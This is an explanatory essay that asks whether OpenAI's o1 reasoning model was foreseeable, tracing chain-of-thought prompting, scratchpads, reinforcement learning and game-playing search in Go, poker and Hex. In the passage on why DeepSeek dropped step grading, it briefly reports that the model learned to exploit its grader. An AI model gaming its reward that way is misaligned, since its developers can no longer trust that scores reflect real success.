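# Was test-time reasoning foreseeable? What came before OpenAI's o1, and what a forecaster could have known

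## What would have had to be foreseen

OpenAI o1 is a large language model, a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released an early version, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. What was new was the training, in which OpenAI used reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) to get the model to write a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. People now call such systems reasoning models. o1 was the first, and within six months the Chinese company DeepSeek and the American company Anthropic had released their own.

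OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, reported large gains over the company's earlier model GPT-4o in mathematics, programming and science. Some observers have since called the idea behind o1 obvious, while some members of the team that built it say they had doubted it would work. These views conflict less than they seem to, because "reasoning models are coming" combines several predictions, and a person in 2022 could have been right to believe some of them and doubt the rest.

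### A model that writes before it answers

By the time o1 appeared, people had been telling ordinary chat models to "think step by step" for two years. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, written on the day of the release, described o1 as a specialised extension of that trick. A chat model such as GPT-4o writes its steps as part of its answer when a prompt asks for them, whereas OpenAI trained o1 to write them every time, before the answer. *Semantic Deception* (2025), an experiment that used both models, makes the same distinction. OpenAI charges users for o1's steps but shows them only a summary. Willison noted that the company advised developers to leave room for about 25,000 hidden tokens, or nearly 20,000 words of English, and warned that an answer could take several minutes.

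In the system card, a safety report released the same day, OpenAI (2024) wrote that the models learn in training to try different strategies and to recognise their mistakes. One reader of *o1 a technical primer*, a post on the Alignment Forum, warned that an announcement is marketing and that such claims, read loosely enough, would fit every language model since GPT-2. Another reader replied with transcripts OpenAI had published, in which o1 tries and drops one decoding scheme after another while working on a cipher. Those transcripts are decent evidence of the behaviour, even if OpenAI picked them, but they reveal little about how OpenAI produced it. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) notes that the exact workings of o1 are not public.

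### The working parts

A chain of thought is the text of a model's intermediate steps. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) repeats the standard example, in which Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three balls each. A model without a chain of thought has to produce "11" at once, while a model using one first writes that two cans of three make six, and that five and six make eleven.

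Training compute is the computation used to make a model. Inference compute, also called "test-time" compute, is the computation used to produce each answer. If a model writes 2,000 tokens instead of 200 to answer a question, its inference compute for that question goes up about tenfold, and its training compute does not change.

Search means generating many possibilities and comparing them before choosing one. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue evaluated more than a hundred million positions a second while it played, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025). Drawing a thousand answers from a language model and keeping the best is a cruder form of search.

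Choosing the best answer requires a verifier, a program or model that judges whether an answer, or a step towards it, is right. Noam Brown, one of the researchers behind o1, explains when checking is easier than solving in a podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. A finished Sudoku is far easier to check than to solve, so spending more time trying possibilities helps. The capital of Bhutan is as hard to check as to name, so thinking longer won't help someone who doesn't know it. Grading only the final answer is called outcome supervision, and grading each step is called process supervision.

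For reinforcement learning the clearest example comes from DeepSeek, which described its own reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek gave a language model a problem, let it write 16 attempts, and had a simple program compare each final answer with the known one. Leave aside a second reward for correct formatting, and suppose that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Each attempt then gets a score:

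score = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

If four of the sixteen attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the text of the right attempts more probable and that of the wrong ones less probable. Nobody marks the individual steps. If all sixteen attempts fail, they all score the same and the model can't learn from comparing them, so the method needs a model that already succeeds sometimes.

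### Six claims

With these parts in hand, the prediction comes apart into six claims.

1. Writing out steps makes large models more accurate.
2. More inference compute keeps buying accuracy over several orders of magnitude, an order of magnitude being a factor of ten.
3. Training a model on its own reasoning, with rewards for answers that a program can check, improves that reasoning.
4. This works in one stream of text, without an outside search program or a grader of steps.
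5. The gains reach beyond games and formal mathematics, the kind in which a computer checks every line of a proof.
6. It arrives by about 2024.

Evidence for one of these claims can be weak evidence for the next, or even count against it. The first two are an example. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (January 2022) reported that worked examples in the prompt made off-the-shelf models much more accurate on arithmetic, provided the models were large. It does not follow that a chain a hundred times longer helps a hundred times more, or at all. The original GPT-4 gained little when people simply asked it to think for longer, according to a primer by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. Voting, which takes the most common of many answers, also had limits. It raised the score of Minerva, a Google model, from 33.6% to 50.3% on a set of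 competition problems, but the benefit levelled off before 100 samples, or less than two orders of magnitude, according to lecture slides from Stanford (2026). A careful reader could accept that steps help and still bet against claim 2.

Claim 3 is listed separately because training made the difference. In DeepSeek's experiment, the model's accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and its reasoning chains grew longer as it improved. DeepSeek attributes the longer chains to the model's own adaptation. That is mostly fair, but the company also doubled the length limit partway through, and both accuracy and length jumped at that point.

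A well-informed person could most easily have gone wrong on claim 4. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo used an external search procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, which plays forward along many branches and uses the results to choose the next move. Anyone who reasoned from AlphaGo to language models would naturally have expected a tree search over sentences, or at least a second model to grade each step. People tried both, including DeepSeek early in the development of R1, and *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises why DeepSeek gave them up. Grading steps failed because nobody could define exactly what counts as one step in general reasoning or reliably judge whether a step was correct, and because the model learned to exploit the grader. For tree search, DeepSeek could not train a good enough model to guide the search.

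It was unclear how o1 worked even after its release. The primer on the Alignment Forum set out four hypotheses, among them graded steps and tree search, and called a single model with no verifier in deployment the leading theory. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), published three months after o1-preview, suggested that o1 revises its work in sequence when it answers but that OpenAI probably used tree search to train it. Since specialists disagreed about the mechanism even after the release, it seems a lot to ask a forecaster to have picked the right one two years earlier. DeepSeek later showed that the plain method is enough, but not that OpenAI had used it.

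Claim 4 should also be worded carefully, to say that the single stream produces most of the gain by itself, because outside methods still improve results. On the AIME, o1 went from 74% with one attempt to 93% when a separate scoring model ranked 1,000 attempts. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, OpenAI drew 10,000 candidate programs per problem from a version of o1, grouped them by behaviour and ranked the groups. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI's account of the work, reports a score of 213 points with this selection system, against 156 for a random choice among the same candidates. o1's successor, o3, then scored about 396 on the same problems without that system, although OpenAI still drew 1,024 attempts per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had used the most computation. Methods that wrap search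 around an ordinary model are limited too. *A Comparative Study on Reasoning Patterns of OpenAI's o1 Model* (2024) built several of them on GPT-4o and found that the ability of the scoring model capped what the extra samples could achieve.

As for claim 5, reinforcement learning had worked in Go and in video games, where the rules supply the reward. According to Epoch AI's primer, nobody knew whether it would work for tasks such as mathematical reasoning in ordinary language, which need broad knowledge of the world. In what follows, claim 5 means a weak version that covers programming and science exam questions. o1 met this version. A strong version would cover everything people ask of a chat model, and o1 did not meet it at its release. In OpenAI's own comparison, human raters preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some tasks in natural language.

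Without claim 6, the prediction could never fail. The forum post *Here's something that confuses me about o1/o3* asks why no laboratory trained such a model in 2022 or early 2023, given how obvious the idea was. A reply points out that in machine learning even a simple idea can take weeks or months of failed runs, during which it is hard to tell a bad idea from a small mistake in the code. Someone who saw the idea in 2022 but expected it to work by 2023, or not until 2035, would have been right about the mechanism and wrong about the date.

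If a forecaster gives each of the six claims a probability of 80%, assuming the ones before it hold, the probability of all six is 0.8 to the sixth power, or 26%. At 90% each, it is 53%. A forecaster can therefore be confident of each claim and still be right not to expect all six to hold. However, if claim 4 had failed and graded steps had turned out to be necessary, reasoning models might still have arrived in a form that most people would have accepted as fulfilling the prediction.

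### What counts as foreseeable

Whether each claim was foreseeable depends on what researchers had published about it by the end of 2022 and by the end of 2023, and what probability that evidence justified at each date. DeepSeek's 2025 paper can help establish what happened, but it cannot raise the probability that a reader in 2022 should have assigned. A low forecast was not necessarily a mistake just because the event happened, since events with a probability of 30% happen three times in ten.

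Tying everything to dates guards against hindsight bias, a well-documented failing of memory and judgement. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, define it as the belief that an event is more predictable after it becomes known than it was before. They distinguish three forms of it, which are distorted memory of one's earlier opinion, the belief that the event was bound to happen, and the belief that one could have predicted it oneself. The Association for Psychological Science's *'I Knew It All Along…Didn't I?'* puts the first two in everyday words: "I said it would happen" and "It had to happen". According to the abstract of *Hindsight Bias*, one cause is that people take the ease with which they understand an outcome as a sign that it was likely all along. This fits o1 well, because the recipe for a reasoning model, at least in DeepSeek's version, is very easy to understand and fits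 into a sentence.

"Foreseeable" can itself mean at least three things, and people who argue about o1 often slide between them.

"Foreseeable" can mean that someone said it beforehand. A single dated text is enough to establish this, but it is rather weak evidence, because in a field full of speculation somebody will have said almost anything. The date is essential because hindsight can distort later recollections. For example, the forum post on the slow arrival of o1 describes countless discussions in 2022 and 2023 of reinforcement learning on chains of thought. That may well be accurate, but it was written from memory after the outcome was known.

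"Foreseeable" can mean that a reader who knew the published work and weighed it sensibly would have given the claim a high probability. This sense matters most to anyone who wants to forecast the next advance, and it is the hardest to establish because it requires judging papers that supported different conclusions.

"Foreseeable" can also mean that most forecasters expected the development. Surveys, prediction markets and published forecasts are evidence of this if they addressed a question close enough to one of the six claims. Forecasters can miss what the evidence supports, or expect something on poor grounds and turn out to be right.

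The o1 team's recollections show that stating an idea is different from expecting it to work. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Brown recalls that he joined OpenAI with the idea that language models, like game-playing programs, should benefit from longer thinking. He adds that this was easier to say than to deliver, and that the path to o1 "was never clear". Hunter Lightman, who had spent most of his time at the company working on getting models to do mathematics, had less conviction. He did not expect a model that predicts one token after another to stop, notice an error and go back, and he changed his mind only when he read transcripts in which one did. These are memories too, from a friendly interview just after a successful launch, a setting that favours stories of overcoming doubt. But hindsight bias usually makes people remember more foresight than they had, so it does not readily explain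 Lightman's memory of doubt. He also had access to results that no outside forecaster could see.

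## Thinking time against training in chess, Go, poker and Hex, up to 2021

Developers can make a game-playing program stronger by improving its judgement beforehand, nowadays by training a neural network, or by letting it calculate for longer before each move. Chess is the oldest example of the second method, which Deep Blue used to beat the world champion in 1997. By 2021 researchers had measured how much thinking time improved play in Go, poker and Hex, and for Hex they had also measured the rate at which it could replace training. These measurements were the earliest good evidence for claim 2, that more inference compute keeps improving accuracy.

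### How the search works

In Go, two players place stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. The game has far too many possible continuations for a program to try them all, so the program needs a way to choose which ones to examine, such as Monte Carlo tree search. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which uses a simple version of this search. A neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The search then builds a tree of possible continuations by repeating four steps.

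1. Select. Starting from the position on the board, the program follows moves already in the tree until it reaches a position that it has not yet examined.
2. Expand. It adds this position to the tree, along with the legal moves from it.
3. Evaluate. The network estimates the chances of winning from there. Older programs had no such network, and played random moves to the end of the game to see who won.
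4. Back up. The program carries the estimate back along the path, adds one to the visit count of each move on it and updates each move's average result.

The selection step decides where the effort goes. At each position the program picks the move with the highest sum of its average result so far and a bonus:

bonus = c × P × √(visits to all moves here) ÷ (1 + visits to this move)

P is the network's probability for the move, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. Take c as 1, and suppose the moves from a position have had 100 visits in total. Move A has a probability of 0.6, 80 visits and an average result of 0.55, so its bonus is 0.6 × 10 ÷ 81, or 0.07, and its total is 0.62. Move B has a lower probability, 0.2, and a lower average, 0.50, but it has had only 9 visits, so its bonus is 0.2 × 10 ÷ 10, or 0.2, and its total is 0.70. The program looks at B next. If B turns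 out badly, its average drops and the search goes back to A.

In training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 of these rounds before each move, which took about 0.4 seconds per move. When playing at full strength, it then chose the move with the most visits.

### Learning from one's own search

Earlier versions of AlphaGo began by learning from thousands of games between humans, as DeepMind (2017) explained when it announced the new program. AlphaGo Zero started with a network that knew nothing and played against itself, searching before every move. For each position it stored the share of visits that each move had received, π, and the eventual result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. DeepMind then adjusted the network to reduce this quantity (I leave out a small penalty that discourages overfitting):

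loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here v is the network's forecast of the result and p is its probability for each move. The first term grows when the forecast is wrong, and the second grows when the network gives a low probability to moves that the search preferred. If the network gives a move a probability of 10% and the search spends 60% of its visits on that move, training pushes the probability towards 60%. The next search then starts from a better guess and can find even better moves. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

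Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), at University College London, had independently developed the same loop. They described it in more general terms in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and called it expert iteration. The apprentice is a fast network, and the expert is a slow search guided by that network. The apprentice plays games to produce positions, the expert finds a better move in each, and the apprentice learns to imitate the expert. The improved apprentice then guides the search, which makes the expert stronger.

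The loop usually uses tree search as the expert, but it can use any procedure that turns extra computation into better decisions than the network makes alone. The size of this improvement limits how much the apprentice can gain in each round.

Anthony and colleagues tested the method on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board of hexagonal cells. Their final program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, when both ran 10,000 rounds of search per move. Apprentices from late in training also comfortably beat earlier experts without using the search those experts relied on. This is a small-scale example of claim 3, a system that improves by training on its own deliberation, although the deliberation here is a tree of board positions rather than a written argument.

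### What search was worth in Go

Researchers compare game programs on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. Only differences matter. If one player's rating is d points above another's, its expected share of wins is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 200 points therefore means about 75% of the games, and a lead of 400 about 91%.

After 40 days of training on a larger network, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. The same network without search, playing the move it gave the highest probability, had a rating of 3,055. That was only 89 points below the first AlphaGo, which had beaten the European champion in 2015 using search and 176 graphics processors. The rating formula converts the gap of 2,130 points into about one win in 200,000 games for the network without search. The exact odds mean little, because nobody played that many games and the ratings come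 from a tournament that included programs of intermediate strength.

At the smaller network's speed, five seconds allow about 20,000 rounds of search, or 14 doublings from a single look at the board. Each doubling was therefore worth roughly 150 points on average, or slightly more if the larger network was slower, as it probably was. But the early doublings may have gained much more than the late ones. In Hex, Anthony and colleagues doubled the search of a program that had no network and already ran 10,000 rounds. The doubled version won 56% of the games, a gain of only 42 points. Adding a trained network to the same search won 97%, even though it halved the speed. So training and search were not just substitutes, because a good network also made each round of search more useful.

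For chess, Silver (2018), the paper on AlphaGo Zero's successor AlphaZero, examines the effects of thinking time and training separately. Its chart of the program's rating over 700,000 training steps holds thinking time at one second per move, so it shows how much training raised the rating but not how much doubling the search would.

### Poker: from a loss to a win

Poker looked less suited to search, because the players cannot see each other's cards. A chess program can analyse the position in front of it and ignore the rest of the game. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) uses a coin game to explain why a poker program cannot. The first player sees how a coin has landed and either sells it or plays. If she plays, the second player guesses how it landed, and the loser pays a dollar. Suppose that selling earns her 50 cents after heads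 and costs her 50 cents after tails. The second player should then guess heads a quarter of the time and tails three quarters. If the two sale values were swapped, he should do the opposite, because the right guess depends on what she could have got by selling, even though nothing has changed in the part of the game where he guesses.

For this reason poker programs did nearly all their computation before play began. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the standard test, has about 10^161 decision points. Researchers solved a smaller version that grouped similar hands together and allowed only a few bet sizes. The program then looked up its moves in the resulting strategy, called a blueprint. Noam Brown, who was then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, recalls in his Stanford lecture slides, *RL for LLMs* (2026), that the annual computer poker competition had become a contest to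 scale up models.

In 2015 the Carnegie Mellon team's program, Claudico, played 80,000 hands against four professionals and lost by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands. A big blind is a forced bet at the start of a hand. Luck affects poker results so much that even this loss was on the edge of statistical significance, according to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021).

Brown and Sandholm then found better ways to search during play. When a hand reaches a certain point, their program solves the rest of it again in finer detail. To deal with the coin problem, it gives the opponent an imaginary option to leave this part of the game and collect what she could have expected elsewhere. The new strategy must hold up against that option. The program can repeat the process as the hand goes on. It can also work out a reply to a bet of $101, which earlier programs would have treated as a bet of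 $100.

Their new program, Libratus, played 120,000 hands against four top professionals in January 2017 and won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. At about the same time, a separate group built DeepStack, which used a similar kind of search. *DeepStack* (2017) reports a win of about 49 big blinds per 100 hands over 44,852 hands, after adjusting for luck. The two margins are not comparable because the programs played different professionals.

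Search was probably the main reason for the turnaround. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) calls repeated solving during play the key breakthrough. It also notes that searching in the first half of a hand would have taken too much computation, so Libratus used a precomputed table there. That table also contributed to its strength, and the match alone can't show how much each contributed.

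The win surprised poker players. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) quotes Brown recalling that people had looked at the 2015 loss and concluded that such programs were far from a threat. But he and Sandholm had posted a version of their search paper on their web pages in 2016, and it gave readers a reason to expect a much stronger program that the 2015 result alone did not.

### Twenty seconds and a factor of 100,000

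In later talks Brown has said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds improved it as much as making its model 100,000 times larger. People often repeat this figure without saying what it measured. His lecture slides cite the 2017 paper and mention "a medium-sized poker game".

The paper's experiments use cut-down versions of hold'em. Flop Hold'em ends after the first three shared cards and has a small and a large version, which differ in the number of possible bets. Turn Hold'em ends after the fourth card. The experiments measure exploitability, which is how much more a perfect opponent could win against a strategy than against ideal play. It is given in thousandths of a big blind per hand, and lower is better. For scale, folding every hand in full hold'em has an exploitability of 750. The table gives exploitability for blueprints with different numbers of card groups, and for the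 smallest blueprint combined with the paper's most elaborate form of search.

| Game | 200 groups | 2,000 groups | Largest blueprint | 200 groups with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Flop Hold'em | 88.7 | 37.4 | 9.1 (30,000 groups) | 9.6 |
| Large Flop Hold'em | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.4 (30,000 groups) | 49.1 |
| Turn Hold'em | 684.6 | 465.1 | 345.5 (20,000 groups) | 113.3 |

In Turn Hold'em, making the blueprint 100 times larger only halved its exploitability, while search cut it to a sixth, or 113.3. Exploitability fell by about 29% for each tenfold increase in the blueprint's size. If that continued, a blueprint without search would have to be about 180,000 times larger to reach 113.3. Extrapolating from the faster fall between 200 and 2,000 groups of hands gives about 45,000 instead. The blueprint's size also has a ceiling, because the game has about 55 million distinct card situations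 at that stage for each sequence of bets. A blueprint 276,000 times larger than the smallest one would not need to group hands at all and would be close to perfect.

So 100,000 is a reasonable figure for Turn Hold'em, which is very likely the game Brown had in mind, but it extrapolates roughly three orders of magnitude beyond the largest blueprint in the experiment. The two versions of Flop Hold'em need no extrapolation, because the largest blueprints without search did slightly better than the small ones with search. Interpolating between the results shows that search was worth a factor of somewhat more than 100 in those games. The exchange rate for the same technique in the same paper therefore differs by about three orders of magnitude, depending on the game.

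The word "model" can also mislead readers who are thinking of language models. Brown and Sandholm's blueprints are strategies for simplified games, although *AI Finds A Way* describes Libratus as based on a neural network. A blueprint's size here is the number of card groups. The experiments compare search with no search, so they don't show the effect of thinking for 40 seconds instead of 20, which is what claim 2 is about.

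### The exchange rate in Hex

Four years later, a single researcher with rented graphics cards made the cleanest measurement of the trade-off between training and thinking time. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. The networks ranged from one layer with one neuron to eight layers with 1,024 neurons each. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and played them against one another, 1,024 games per pair. Hex suited the experiment because its difficulty grows with the board and an existing program plays perfectly on boards of this size, which let him set perfect play at zero on the Elo scale.

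For each board he took the best rating that any network had reached with a given amount of training compute. Between random play and perfect play, these best ratings follow a simple law:

Elo = 510 × log₁₀(training compute) − 430 × board size − 4,400

Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations. On a 9 by 9 board, training with 10^15 operations gives a rating of −620, and 10^16 gives −110, which is about a 35% chance of winning against perfect play. Ten times the training adds roughly 500 points and twice the training adds about 150, enough to win around 70% of games against the player with less training. Each step up in board size multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Progress was smooth throughout, and a fit to small boards, which need far less compute, predicted the results on larger ones quite accurately.

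These experiments all used a search of 64 positions per move. Jones then added what he describes as a small extra piece of work, suggested by Jared Kaplan. On the 9 by 9 board, he varied the search from 1 to 512 positions per move and looked for combinations of training and search that produced equal strength. With ten times more training compute, a player could reach the same strength with about one-fifteenth of the search.

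Suppose one player was trained with 10^15 operations and searches 300 positions per move. A player trained with 10^16 operations needs to search only 20 positions per move to match it, and one trained with 10^17 needs between one and two. More training can reduce the search little further, because a player must search at least one position. A player that searches ten times as many positions needs only about one-seventh as much training to play equally well.

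Which of the first two players uses less computation overall depends on how much they play. Jones found that a network needing about 500,000 operations to assess a position was large enough for perfect play on this board. If both players use such a network, the first uses 280 × 500,000, or 140 million, more operations on each move but 9 × 10^15 fewer in training. Its total would catch up with the second player's after about 64 million moves. Search therefore takes far less computation overall for a handful of difficult games, but it may not for a service with a vast number of users.

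Jones had expected search to take far less compute than training and was surprised that one could replace the other at a nearly even rate. His explanation was that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in every position that might come up. That seems right to me, and it would apply to language as well as Hex.

The experiment had limits that mattered for extrapolation. For any one network, the gain from more search eventually flattened out. Increasing search from 1 to 512 positions had the same effect as about 200 times more training, far less than 100,000. The networks were tiny, and Jones warned that the smoothness might be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules. Even so, this was the first published measure of the trade-off between training and thinking time that a forecaster could use, and Epoch AI refitted the data for its own estimate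 in 2023.

### Why language might have been different

All of these programs had exact rules, which a language model answering a question does not. Silver and colleagues list the knowledge they gave AlphaGo Zero, starting with perfect knowledge of the rules. The program uses the rules to find the legal moves, work out the position after each one, and score finished games. Trying a move this way takes almost no computation. Nobody can write down such rules for most real situations or most written arguments.

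Games also have a clear winner, so their results could supply the reward for training and a check on the search's estimates. Mathematics problems with known answers offer a similar check, but essays and advice do not. Self-play also carries over poorly to other domains. In a 2025 interview, Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Brown explains that in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play converges on a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. That guarantee is of little use outside such games, and he expects self-play in a field like mathematics to produce odd behaviour.

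In February 2023, in Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023), Brown said that using extra computation at inference could bring "huge gains" for language models, but that the methods in poker and Go had been "relatively domain specific". He called a general method an open question, although he had spent years on the subject and had good reason to be optimistic about it.

At the end of 2021, a forecaster had strong evidence for claims 2 and 3 within games, and good reason to take both seriously elsewhere. The evidence had no bearing on claim 1, since none of these programs wrote anything, and it did not settle claim 5. It was misleading about claim 4, because every one of these programs, at full strength, relied on a search procedure outside its network or blueprint. AlphaGo Zero's network was more than 2,000 Elo points weaker without search.

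## Writing out the steps: scratchpads, chain-of-thought prompting and majority voting, 2017–2022

A language model can write down intermediate results and read them back. In 2017 researchers needed a purpose-built network to do this, and it did only somewhat better than guessing on algebra problems. By 2022 anyone could get a model to write out its steps by adding a sentence to a question. Most of the evidence for claim 1, that written steps make large models more accurate, comes from these years.

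### Algebra problems with written reasons

Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017), in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, collected about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems, each with a rationale, meaning a written explanation of the answer. About a third were practice questions for exams such as the GMAT, and paid online workers wrote the rest as variations on these. In one problem, the task is to find the probability that two cards drawn from a pack are both kings. According to its rationale, there are 1,326 possible pairs of cards and 6 of them are pairs of kings, so the probability is 6/1,326, or 1/221.

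To write a rationale, their network produced a program in which each instruction either wrote a word or did a calculation, such as a division. A modern language model would instead write the rationale word by word. The rationales made training possible because the network needed to find only an operation or two to account for each next word. When trained on the final answer alone, it had to find a long series of correct operations, and it failed.

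The finished system answered 36.4% of 250 test problems correctly, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Most of the problems it solved needed only one or two operations.

This is weaker evidence that writing out steps helps than it looks. The ordinary networks that Ling and colleagues used for comparison also trained on rationales, and scored between 20.2% and 20.8%. The simplest of them often wrote little more than "Answer should be D". The successful system differed in that it could calculate. A reader in 2017 could conclude that explanations help a network learn, but not that writing them out makes its answers more accurate.

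### What GPT-3's users noticed

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and some of its users soon found that it did better when they got it to write out its reasoning. The *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, a collection of links on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, lists several of their posts. Some are by 4chan users who played a text-adventure game. One of them used a scene from a visual novel to get GPT-3 to work through arithmetic. Another user, called blixt, found that it helped to have the model add an "internal monologue" in parentheses.

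People post the examples that work, so these posts can't show how often the trick failed. But their dates show that the basic idea of claim 1 was public more than a year before researchers at Google measured it.

### Scratchpads

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, tested the idea on tasks that follow an exact procedure. GPT-3 struggled to add numbers with more than three digits, and large models that could write a short program often could not predict what it would output. Nye and colleagues trained models to write their working in a "scratchpad" before the answer. For 29 + 57, the training text went through these steps:

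1. Copy out the problem, with a carry of 0.
2. Add 9 and 7, write down 6 and a carry of 1, and keep 2 + 5 for the next line.
3. Add 2, 5 and the carry, and write 8 in front of the 6.
4. Close the scratchpad and give the answer, 86.

The training itself was ordinary. The model learned to predict this text from the problem, and in the test it saw only the problem.

The researchers trained models of up to a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on 100,000 sums with one to eight digits. Models with a scratchpad solved such sums once they were above a certain size, while models trained to answer directly failed at every size. On sums with nine or ten digits, longer than any in training, the direct models failed completely, while the scratchpad models improved steadily as they got larger.

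The scratchpad models had also seen more text about each sum in training, which might have explained their advantage. To test this, Nye and colleagues took models trained with scratchpads and then trained them to answer directly. These models did no better than models that had never seen a scratchpad. So the benefit seems to come from writing the steps while answering, as claim 1 requires.

Predicting the output of computer programs was harder. The scratchpad for this task was a trace that listed each line as the program ran it, with the value of every variable afterwards. The researchers used a model with 137 billion parameters and counted a task as solved only if the model got all three test inputs right. After training on 374 tasks, the model solved 5.1% of the test tasks with the scratchpad and 10.3% when it answered directly. The researchers then had the model write about 17,000 more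 programs, ran them to get correct traces, and trained on those as well. The score with the scratchpad rose to 17.3%, and the score for direct answers fell to 5.1%. Adding data from human programmers and single lines of code raised the scratchpad score to 26.6%.

Even these scores cover only the easier cases, 212 of the 500 test tasks, because the model could write at most 512 tokens and the researchers dropped every task with a longer trace. Somebody also had to supply the correct steps, which is simple for addition or a computer program but laborious for most other problems. To get around this, Nye and colleagues called reinforcement learning a clear next step, with rewards for right answers and larger rewards for shorter scratchpads. This proposal, published in December 2021, is close to claim 3, although they had not tried it and its preference for brevity is contrary to what o1 later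 did.

### Chain-of-thought prompting

A month later, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Jason Wei and colleagues at Google, got models to write out their steps without that training. The researchers put eight problems with worked answers in the prompt before the question. The paper illustrates the method with a shorter prompt that has one example, the problem about Roger's tennis balls. Its worked answer ends "5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11." The prompt then asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the prompt gave only the final answer to Roger's problem. When the prompt included the worked answer, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

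Their main test was GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that need several steps. The table gives the percentage solved by Google's LaMDA and PaLM models and OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The GPT-3 sizes are presumed.

| Model | Parameters | Bare answers in prompt | Worked answers in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
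| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

The smaller models wrote fluent steps that made no sense, and scored slightly lower than when they answered directly. Wei and colleagues concluded that the method works only at around 100 billion parameters. Their results fit that only loosely, since a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model tripled its score with the method and beat a LaMDA model twice as large. Size was probably a proxy for general ability. Nobody could have predicted the gain by extrapolating from small models, because writing out steps lowered the scores of most of them.

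PaLM's 56.9% slightly beat the previous record of 55%, which OpenAI had set by training GPT-3 on such problems and adding a trained verifier. Google had not trained PaLM on the task. Wei and colleagues concluded that an ordinary prompt gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. A forecaster who extrapolated benchmark scores from ordinary prompts had therefore been projecting that lower bound instead of the models' full ability.

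The researchers ruled out some simpler explanations for the improvement by testing other prompts on the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA. In one test, the model wrote a row of dots before its answer, as many as there were characters in the equation it needed. It scored 6.4%, no better than with no steps, so extra tokens alone did not help. It scored 5.4% when it wrote only the equation, and 6.1% when it gave the reasoning after the answer. To improve, the model had to write its reasoning in words before answering.

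Writing out steps helped more on some problems than on others. The largest PaLM scored 94.1% on single-step arithmetic questions with or without them, but on a set of multi-step questions they raised its score from 42.2% to 94.7%. Outside mathematics, steps raised its score from 80.5% to 95.4% on judging whether sentences about sport were plausible, but only from 78.1% to 79.9% on a common-sense quiz. With steps, it scored 35.8% on the algebra problems from 2017, about the same as Ling and colleagues' small network with its built-in calculator.

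The wording of the examples mattered too. On a task that asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people each flip it or leave it alone, LaMDA scored 99.6% with examples written by one researcher and 71.4% with examples written by another. Two of the researchers could not write a prompt that got a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third could.

### One sentence instead of eight examples

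Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, removed the worked examples to test whether they were teaching the model how to solve the problems. They added only "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model write. They then fed its text back with the words "Therefore, the answer is" to get a final answer.

Adding one sentence to the prompt, the same for every task, raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%. Prompts with eight examples scored 15.6% when the examples gave only the answers and 48.7% when they showed the working. The single sentence therefore achieved most of the gain that worked examples did. The model could already reason step by step, and only the prompt had to change. This also bears on claim 3, because reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds sometimes.

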